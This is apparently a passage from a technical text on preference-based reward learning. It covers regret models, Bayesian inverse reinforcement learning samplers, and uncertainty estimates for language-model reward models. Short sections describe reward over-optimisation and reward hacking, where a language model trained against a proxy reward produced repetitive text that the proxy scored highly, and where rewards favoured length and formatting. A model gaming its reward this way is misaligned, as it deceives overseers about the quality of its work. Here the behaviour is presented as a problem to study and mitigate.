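Suppose that every step has a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal, and that two clips start five steps from the goal. In one clip the vehicle takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people prefer each clip half the time. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

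The two models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The summed-reward model favours the first, because only the second contains any damage, while the regret model favours the second. The models can also disagree because of luck. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high summed reward, but the same regret as buying a losing one.

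### What unlimited comparisons can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people answer according to regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof uses the fact that a clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. The most preferred clips therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The identified reward function may still differ from the true one.

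The summed-reward model does not guarantee this, even when people follow it exactly. Knox and colleagues give three cases in which it fails:

- *People answer without any noise.* Suppose a safe action gives 0, and a gamble gives either a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice only if the prize exceeds 10. But people always rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Noisy answers would help here, because the error rates depend on the size of the gaps.
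- *The task can end early.* Comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, and here the constant matters. If each step gives +1 instead of −1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.
- *Each clip is a single step.* The discount factor then has no effect on the answers, although it often affects which policy is best.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move had a small cost. After learning the rules, the players compared pairs of three-step clips, and the final dataset had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The researchers measured each model's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. Random guessing has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62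 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model.

The regret model fits better, but neither fits well. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities, for the answer the person gave, of about 57% under the regret model and 54% under the summed-reward model. With small sets of answers, the regret model more often led to near-optimal deliveries, and with large sets both models always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without that batch it did worse than random driving.

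The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful when they know little about the task. It also takes a lot of computation, because V* and Q* depend on the reward function the learner is trying to find, so the learner must solve the task again for every new guess at that function. Knox and colleagues approximated these values by working out in advance what a fixed collection of policies would achieve, then using the best of those policies for each guess.

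### Mistaking regret for reward

If people answer according to regret, it is puzzling that the summed-reward model has worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. A learner that fits the summed-reward model looks for a number for each step, such that the clip with the higher total tends to win. With regret-based answers, the numbers that fit are those of the optimal advantage function,

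A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others.

The learner then mistakes the advantage function for a reward, but the best policies stay the same. No step earns more than 0, so an agent gets the highest possible total, 0, by taking the best action every time. In simulations, an agent trained on the advantage function also needed less practice than one trained on the true reward, because each step's number already reflects its long-term consequences.

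The learner has only an estimate of the advantage function, and comparisons of clips of equal length do not determine its overall level. If the estimate is slightly too high, the agent can find a loop of states whose total estimated advantage is positive and go around it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared maximizing this total with simply picking the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better. Adding steps with zero reward after a task ends, to show the learner that nothing more happens, reduces the error but does not remove it.

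The argument also applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next response, as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If the score is a reward, ignoring later turns is hard to justify in a long conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. The code is the same in both cases. However, the advantage interpretation depends on annotators considering the rest of the conversation when they compare responses, and the paper's experiments used only simulated preferences in grid worlds.

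### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Researchers usually try to find a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to fit the model. They taught participants the reward function of the delivery game and then used one of three methods to influence how they compared clips:

- *Showing the number.* The screen displayed the summed reward or the regret of each clip, without telling participants to use it.
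- *Training.* Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing by it. They then compared clips without seeing the numbers, either in the same game or in a new one about a spaceship.
- *Rewording the question.* The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

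The table shows how often people chose the clip that a model ranks higher, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | Fit to summed reward | Fit to regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

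Without any influence, people's answers fit regret better than summed reward in every experiment, as in the earlier data, which left less room to improve the fit to regret. Training people to use regret did not carry over to the new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. Participants who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to focus than those who had learned to add up rewards, rating the difficulty 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for summed reward. In a version of the game with random teleportation, no wording significantly improved the fit to the intended model.

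A better fit usually led to a better learned reward, with one exception. After training in the same game, people followed the summed-reward model much more closely, but the rewards inferred with it led to poor behaviour. The cause was probably the problem with tasks that end early, since the randomly chosen clips included too few pairs in which one vehicle reached the end and the other did not. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results. Training people to follow a model is therefore of limited use if the reward can't be identified from that model.

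The first method was tested on about 40 people in each group, but the others on only nine or ten. Showing the number also requires knowing the true reward, which leaves nothing to learn, so it only demonstrates that people can be influenced. Training and rewording are usable in practice, but so far the evidence comes from small grid games whose rules the researchers had taught.

### Choosing in order to teach

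The models so far assume that the person chooses whatever they think is best. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them may instead choose what is most informative. For example, a cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken might wash their hands with exaggerated care to make clear that raw meat must not touch other food.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models teaching by demonstration in three steps. A person who is just doing a task follows the noisy-rational model, which gives each trajectory j a probability P(j | R) given the reward function R. An observer applies Bayes' rule to get P(R | j). A teacher anticipates this inference and chooses j with probability proportional to P(R | j)^α, where α measures how strongly they favour informative trajectories.

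For example, suppose someone heading for goal X is equally likely to take either of two paths, while someone heading for goal Y takes the first path 40% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer gives X a probability of 56% after seeing the first path and 83% after seeing the second. A teacher showing that the goal is X, who chooses each path in proportion to that probability raised to the power α, takes the second path 60% of the time when α = 1 and 88% of the time when α = 5.

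People act differently when they are teaching than when they are just doing a task. In one experiment, participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Half just played, and the other half earned extra if a partner could learn the rules from watching them. The teachers took detours over several kinds of safe tile and sometimes went back and forth between them. On average they revisited 1.38 tiles per round, compared with 0.10 for those who just played. A standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' moves than from the other players', even though it assumed that the teachers were simply doing the task.

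An algorithm that expects teaching could in principle learn even more, but it may be unclear whether the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which assumption is safer. A literal person just pursues the objective, and a literal robot assumes the person is doing that. A pedagogic person acts to teach a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching in this way. They prove that, when the person and the robot share the same objective, a pedagogic robot does worse with a literal person than a literal robot does with a pedagogic person.

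The theorem holds because the literal robot makes the best possible use of a literal person's behaviour, and the pedagogic person chooses the behaviour that works best with a literal robot. A pedagogic robot therefore can't do better with a literal person than a literal robot does, and a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one. This makes taking behaviour literally safer for a robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is watching. Milli and Dragan also tested this on data from people who were teaching. The results supported the theorem and showed that pedagogic interpretation is sensitive to differences between how people teach and how the model expects them to.

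## Computing the posterior from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does, but a demonstration rarely contains enough evidence to single one out. A driver who avoids the motorway may dislike speed, tolls or lorries. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore proposed computing a posterior over reward functions instead of choosing one. Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for this posterior, but computing it takes a lot of computer time, which most later work has tried to reduce.

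### The likelihood of a demonstration

The previous section treated a demonstration as one choice among whole trajectories. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a series of choices, one per action. How good an action is depends on what it leads to, so their model replaces the reward in the noisy-rational formula with the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. For a demonstration D, the likelihood is

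P(D | R) = Π [ exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b)) ].

The product runs over the state-action pairs in D, and the sum runs over every action b available in state s. Multiplying the terms assumes that the person follows a fixed policy and isn't still exploring. Since each pair has its own term, a demonstration can have gaps. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists this as an advantage of the method. The formula is slightly inconsistent, because it models the person as making mistakes but valuing each action as if they would never make another.

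The prior can encode what the learner knows about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, one concentrated near zero when most states have little or no reward, and one with peaks at high and low rewards when the person is probably heading for a goal.

### An example with three rooms

Suppose a museum has three rooms on a one-way route from room 1 to room 3. Each minute, a visitor either stays or moves to the next room. The learner assumes that exactly one room gives the visitor a reward of 1 per minute and that the others give nothing, and it starts by considering each room equally likely to be the rewarding one. The discount factor γ is 0.5 and β is 2. The visitor moves from room 1 to room 2 and then stays there for another minute.

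Under the hypothesis that the visitor likes room 2, the calculation is:

1. Staying in room 2 forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Moving on is worth 1, for the current minute.
2. In room 1, moving on is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, because the visitor reaches room 2 a minute later. Waiting another minute first halves this to 0.5.
3. The visitor therefore leaves room 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%, and stays in room 2 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%. The likelihood is the product, 0.644.

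The same steps give the other two rows.

| Visitor likes | Q* in room 1 (stay, move) | Q* in room 2 (stay, move) | P(leaves room 1) | P(stays in room 2) | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 11.9% | 50% | 0.060 | 7% |
| Room 2 | 0.5, 1 | 2, 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 0.644 | 74% |
| Room 3 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 62.2% | 26.9% | 0.167 | 19% |

Leaving room 1 is strong evidence against liking it but hardly distinguishes between the other two hypotheses. Staying in room 2 favours room 2 over room 3 by a factor of 3.3.

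### The cost of planning

Computing each row of the table required solving a planning problem, which means finding the best course of action under that row's reward function. This is easy for three rooms but slow for a large task, and the learner must repeat it for every candidate reward function. Comparisons mostly avoid this planning, because under the summed-reward model their likelihood depends only on the rewards of the two options.

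The simplest algorithm is enumeration. The designer lists possible values for each unknown reward. The algorithm multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every combination of values, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The only error comes from the spacing of the values. But each combination requires solving a planning problem, so with ten possible values per room, three rooms require solving 1,000 problems and nine rooms require solving a billion. Enumeration is practical only when a few numbers determine the whole reward function.

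### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids checking every combination by wandering through the reward functions and spending more time on the probable ones. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, takes the demonstration, the prior and a model of the environment, and returns a list of sampled reward functions:

1. Start from a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
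2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random.
3. Divide its prior times likelihood by that of the current one. If the ratio is above 1, move there. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio.
4. Record the current reward function and go back to step 2.

In the long run, the chain visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The term P(D), which is hard to compute, cancels in the ratio of posterior probabilities. In the museum example, a chain at the room 2 hypothesis would accept a move to the room 3 hypothesis with probability 0.167/0.644, or 26%, and would always accept the reverse move.

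PolicyWalk also reduces the amount of planning. As long as the optimal policy stays the same, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so the algorithm plans again only when some action has a higher Q-value than the one the current policy chooses.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the number of states N, if no reward exceeds roughly 1/N. They regard this cap as harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards. But only the product of β and reward affects behaviour, so capping rewards at 1/N has the same effect as dividing β by N. In large tasks, the guarantee therefore covers only learners that assume the person acts almost at random.

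The chain can be slow for two reasons. Large steps are mostly rejected, while small steps produce successive samples that are nearly identical. The bigger problem is planning. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the chain requires thousands of planning runs, each of which can take hours when planning requires training a neural network.

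### Sampling values first

Going from rewards to Q-values is hard, but going from Q-values to rewards is easy. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the value of what follows, gives

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state s′, and E averages over the possible next states. In the museum, under the room 2 hypothesis, leaving room 1 has a Q-value of 1 and the best value in room 2 is 2. The reward in room 1 must therefore be 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

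In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used this to build a sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes Q-values, uses them to compute the likelihood, and derives the rewards from them only to evaluate the prior. Because this calculation is smooth, the sampler can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to take long steps that will probably be accepted. The table shows how many seconds each sampler needs to produce the equivalent of one independent sample in square gridworlds. The middle row is PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo added.

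| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

On the smallest grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk gave matching posteriors, which captured an ambiguity that a single estimate would miss. The demonstrator always headed for a corner square where the task ended. This behavior fits a positive reward in that corner, but it also fits a mildly negative one if the other squares are negative too, since the demonstrator may have wanted to end the task. Some such ambiguities remain no matter how many demonstrations there are, as a later section explains.

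ValueWalk also works in environments with continuous states, where a neural network or similar function has to represent the Q-values. It is still slow there, taking between 2 and 19 hours of computing on simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means and variances, and the algorithm looks for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising

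E[ln P(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ P(R)),

where E averages over reward functions drawn from q. The first term is larger when q explains the demonstrations well, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior.

The first term still contains Q*, so the planning problem remains. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, avoids it by training two neural networks together. One gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and the other gives Q-values. A penalty with an adjustable weight keeps the two consistent with the Bellman equation. Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to records of intensive-care patients, and it was good at predicting when doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. The inferred reward for ventilation rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell, which makes medical sense.

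AVRIL trains in minutes, but its posterior is too narrow. Different reward functions imply different Q-values, and AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues found that the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle on their nine-state grid were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

### Variational inference over values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method, QVIRL, fits a normal distribution over the Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. The normal distribution includes the correlations between Q-values, which matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state changes no action probability. A learner can therefore be unsure of the overall level of the Q-values but sure of the differences between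 them.

The Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. QVIRL approximates this maximum with a normal distribution, adding one action at a time. It uses another approximation for the likelihood.

The QVIRL experiments used 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds with five demonstrations of five steps each. The reference posterior was 5,000 samples from ValueWalk. The policy scores are for a policy that maximises average return under each method's posterior.

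| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Distance from the reference's action predictions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Policy score (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did, but AVRIL's contained it only about half the time, even though AVRIL's penalty weight was tuned to match the reference as closely as possible. But AVRIL's predictions of the demonstrator's actions were almost as close to the reference as QVIRL's. Testing only a method's action predictions, as in the intensive-care study, can therefore miss a badly wrong posterior over rewards.

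QVIRL took between 2 and 15 minutes on one processor core for every task except video games. It is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw screen images. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns only a point estimate, scored 20.0 and 740, and both differences are within the margin of error.

All the demonstrators in these tests were programs that followed the noisy-rational model, and the learner was given the correct β. The intervals are therefore reliable only if the human model is right. In a separate test with wrong values of β, Bajgar and colleagues found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was better than overestimating it.

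### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Most large applications, including route planning in Google Maps, learn a single reward function instead of computing the posterior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a common way to do this. It describes each path by features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumes that a path's reward is a weighted sum of these. It then looks for the most spread-out distribution over paths whose average features match those of the demonstrations. As in the derivation from maximum entropy above, this distribution is the noisy-rational formula, with β = 1 and whole paths as the options.

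The algorithm searches for the weights that make the demonstrated paths most probable. For each feature, it compares the average in the demonstrations with the average the model predicts. If drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, it raises the weight for motorways. When each action has only one possible outcome, any local optimum the search finds is also a global optimum.

The person now chooses between whole paths rather than one action at a time, and this changes the predictions. Suppose three equally good paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. The path model gives each a probability of one third. The Q* model gives 50% to the separate path and 25% to each of the others, because the first decision is between two equally good actions.

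Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The most probable route under the path model shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual route, compared with 77.3% for the Q* model. The path model also gave the actual routes a probability about 2.9 times as high, on average, as the Q* model did.

When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probability of its random events. The problem is that the path model then predicts behaviour as if people could choose those outcomes. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of winning 10. The winning path has weight 0.01 × e⁹, or about 81, and not buying has weight 1, so the model predicts that people buy the ticket 99% of the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how to fix this by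 maximising only the entropy of the person's actions, given what they knew at each step. The model then uses the ticket's average net payoff, −0.9, and predicts that people buy it 29% of the time.

The shortcut loses the uncertainty because it keeps only one estimate. If the demonstrators never drive on gravel, no finite weight for gravel fits best, just as no finite gap best fits unanimous comparisons. A posterior would instead cover weights that make gravel anything from slightly bad to terrible, and the path model can serve as the likelihood for computing it. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) credits Choi and Kim with interpreting maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in a Bayesian framework, as a search for the most probable reward function.

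### Guarding against bad cases

If a system only has to do well on average, it doesn't need the whole posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior mean of the reward. This is because the expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so averaging the rewards first gives the same result as averaging the returns.

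The action with the highest average reward can still carry a small chance of disaster. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely reward functions. A shortcut earns 10 under nine of them and −50 under the tenth, while a detour always earns 3. The shortcut is better on average, at 4. A planner that considers only the worst case would take the detour, but it would do so even if the bad reward function had a probability of one in a million.

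Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a compromise called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior. For the worst 10%, the shortcut has a CVaR of −50 and the detour has 3. If the bad case is one in a million, the shortcut's CVaR is almost 10. For a return X and a worst fraction of 1 − α, the definition is

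CVaR(X) = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

With a finite set of sampled reward functions, the search for the best policy becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. A second parameter sets the balance between CVaR and average return. Brown and colleagues would make a car cautious about an unfamiliar object on the road, but a vacuum cleaner much less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

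How well cautious planning works depends on how well the posterior describes unlikely cases. In the 100 gridworlds, planning for the worst 10% of cases with ValueWalk's posterior raised the average return in those cases by 2.2 points and lowered the overall average by 4.4. With QVIRL's posterior, it raised the average in the worst cases by 0.7 points, which was within the margin of error, and lowered the overall average by 16.8.

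### Choosing which demonstration to request

The posterior also shows which further demonstrations would be useful. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state x with the highest expected information gain,

EIG(x) = E[ln P(τ | R, x) − ln P(τ | x)],

where τ is the demonstration the person would give. This measures how much better the learner could predict the demonstration if it knew the reward function. The algorithm estimates it by drawing reward functions from the posterior and simulating a demonstration for each.

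Suppose the learner in the museum example can ask what the visitor would do for one more minute, starting in a room the learner chooses. Given the path the learner has already seen, the expected information gain is 0.08 bits for room 1, 0.21 bits for room 2 and zero for room 3, where the visitor has no choice. The learner should therefore ask about room 2.

The seemingly simpler rule of asking for demonstrations wherever the person's actions are hardest to predict can fail. Bajgar and colleagues tested a published rule of this kind in a gridworld with a "jail" square that had no way out. Every action in the jail has the same result, so the demonstrator picks at random there. The rule requested demonstrations from the jail every time, and these gave no information about the reward function. Expected information gain avoids this problem because knowing the reward function would not make those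 actions any easier to predict.

In the same experiments, one whole trajectory was more informative than one isolated action, but less informative than the same number of actions from separately chosen states. Which kind of demonstration to request depends on what is easier for the person. For example, a driver would probably rather drive for a few minutes than label dozens of unrelated snapshots.

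This method needs a posterior that is accurate and quick to update. When used to choose up to 30 demonstrations in gridworlds, QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects demonstrations to learn a policy that is probably close to optimal. It bounds the expected number of demonstrations needed to do so, even if the demonstrator makes mistakes.

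## Uncertainty in the reward models of language models

The reward model of a language model can have billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is far too many for the samplers in the previous section, so researchers who want a posterior have to approximate it.

### What ordinary training leaves out

For each comparison i, let d_i be the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the other response. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over n comparisons,

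L = (1/n) Σ ln(1 + exp(−d_i)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotator's choice has probability 1/(1 + exp(−d_i)), so each term in the sum is the negative logarithm of that probability. Minimising the loss maximises the product of these probabilities, which is the likelihood of the dataset. Ordinary training therefore gives a maximum-likelihood estimate, with no measure of its uncertainty.

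The trained model predicts a probability for each comparison, but that probability describes how much people's answers vary, not how unsure the learner is. A prediction of 50% could mean that annotators split evenly on thousands of similar pairs, or that the training data contained no similar pairs.

The difference matters once a system searches for responses with high scores. In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on its choices. They then trained a language model against the proxy for a long time. Given a prompt for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the language model repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy gave this response a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9. This is reward over-optimisation,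 in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure falls. A good posterior would be wide for such a response, because nothing in the training data resembles it.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation adds a posterior to a reward model after ordinary training:

1. Give the weights a prior, usually a normal distribution centred on zero with variance 1/λ.
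2. Find the most probable weights by minimising n × L plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights.
3. Calculate the curvature H at that point, which is the matrix of second derivatives. It measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change.
4. Treat the function from step 2 as quadratic near its minimum. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹.

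A simple reward model might have only two weights, one for citing a source and one for writing in Latin, each with a prior variance of 1. Annotators see ten pairs of responses that differ only in whether they cite a source, and they choose the response with the source eight times. The most probable weight for citing a source is 0.90. The curvature there is 10 × 0.71 × 0.29 + 1 = 3.06, so the standard deviation is 1/√3.06, or 0.57. With 80 choices out of 100, the weight would be 1.31 and the standard deviation 0.24.

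No response was in Latin, so the weight on Latin keeps its prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the first ten comparisons, an English response and a Latin response that both cite a source have the same estimated reward, 0.90, but the standard deviation is 0.57 for the English one and 1.15 for the Latin one. In general, if the reward is a weighted sum of features z, its variance is zᵀH⁻¹z.

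For a whole language model, H would have more entries than any computer can store. One solution is to apply the method only to the final layer. Another, used by Yang and colleagues, is to apply it to low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights fixed and add a small trainable correction. Even then, the exact curvature takes too much computation. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two further shortcuts. The first replaces the curvature with the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. The second treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones.

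The last step is to turn uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about the rewards. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains, the method treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near the fitted values, so a normal distribution over weights gives a normal distribution over outputs. The main weakness of the Laplace approximation is that it only describes weights near one solution and leaves out very different weights that would fit the comparisons equally well.

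### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The average of their scores is used as the reward, and the standard deviation measures uncertainty. To save computation, developers often train only small networks on top of one shared, frozen language model.

Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so two members of an ensemble could rank every response identically while one scores each response 10 points higher. The standard deviation would then be large even though the members agree on the ranking. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods, therefore adds a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. A second penalty keeps each member near its own random starting point so that the members stay different.

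Ensembles are usually small, so their uncertainty estimates are rough. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, calculate that with five members, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. They also cite earlier evidence that members can share failure modes. If all members learned from the same data and the same language model, they may all overrate the same bad response, and the ensemble's uncertainty estimate will be low because they agree.

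### Models that output a distribution

Instead of adding uncertainty afterwards, some researchers train the reward model to produce it. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the model N example comparisons that illustrate what a user wants, followed by a new pair of responses. The model outputs a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, over the probability z that the user prefers the first response. The mean μ follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and a second number τ sets how narrow the distribution is. When the first response is the preferred one, the loss is

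−E[ln z] + (λ/N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ uniform).

The first term is smaller when the model gives the observed choice a high probability. The second pulls the distribution towards the uniform prior, less strongly when there are more examples. Hong and colleagues prove that for a single comparison the loss has one minimum, at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), τ = 2 + N/λ.

With λ = 0.1 and one example, the best μ is 11/12, or about 92%, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%. However, τ at this minimum depends only on λ and the number of examples, N, so the width of the distribution does not reflect how relevant those examples are to the new pair.

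The method's main advantage is that it adapts to new preferences without retraining. Its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, while an ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with none. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy, which an ordinary reward model cannot do. Hong and colleagues also reversed a varying share of the examples and measured how closely the share of the model's choices that were reversed matched the share of reversed examples. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 10 percentage points, compared with 25 without the pull towards the prior.

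Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead use a prior to discourage the model from relying on superficial features. They write the reward as Σ θ_k Φ_k, where θ_k is how strongly a response shows factor k, and Φ_k is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Both are non-negative, and Gamma priors push most of their values towards zero. They then use variational inference to fit each unknown with a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive values and is easy to sample from. The likelihood is still the Bradley-Terry model.

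With 40,000 comparisons and a small language model, this raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. On test pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Llama 3.1 8B, trained against such a reward, improved on five of eight benchmarks and got worse on three, and two benchmarks accounted for almost all of the average gain. In a blind test on 50 pairs, two experts preferred the trained model's responses 51% of the time and the original's 31%. The prior favours explanations with few factors but does not separate biases from preferences, so a bias that explains enough choices can still keep a large weight.

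### Comparing the methods

*RewardUQ* compared four methods: an ensemble of small networks, an ensemble of adapters, a Laplace approximation on the final layer, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on repeated runs. Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction about which of two responses is preferred counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

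The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Most earlier studies had not started from such a model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, probably because larger models were more overconfident.

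The four methods were similarly well calibrated. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. The error for the intervals was below one point, but this measure only counts frequencies that fall outside the interval, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. The comparison did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models.

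### Penalising uncertain rewards

The most direct use of the posterior is to lower the score of responses whose reward is uncertain. If a response's reward has mean m and standard deviation s, the system maximises m − k s or m − k s², where k sets the degree of caution.

Hahami and colleagues derive the second formula from a worst-case argument. An imaginary opponent replaces the posterior p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays a cost c for each unit of KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

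min over Q of { E_Q[r] + c × KL(Q ‖ p) } = −c ln E_p[exp(−r/c)].

For a normal posterior, this equals m − s²/(2c). It approaches the mean as c grows large and the lowest reward that p allows as c approaches zero. Two common rules for ensembles, taking the average and taking the minimum, are therefore limits of the same formula.

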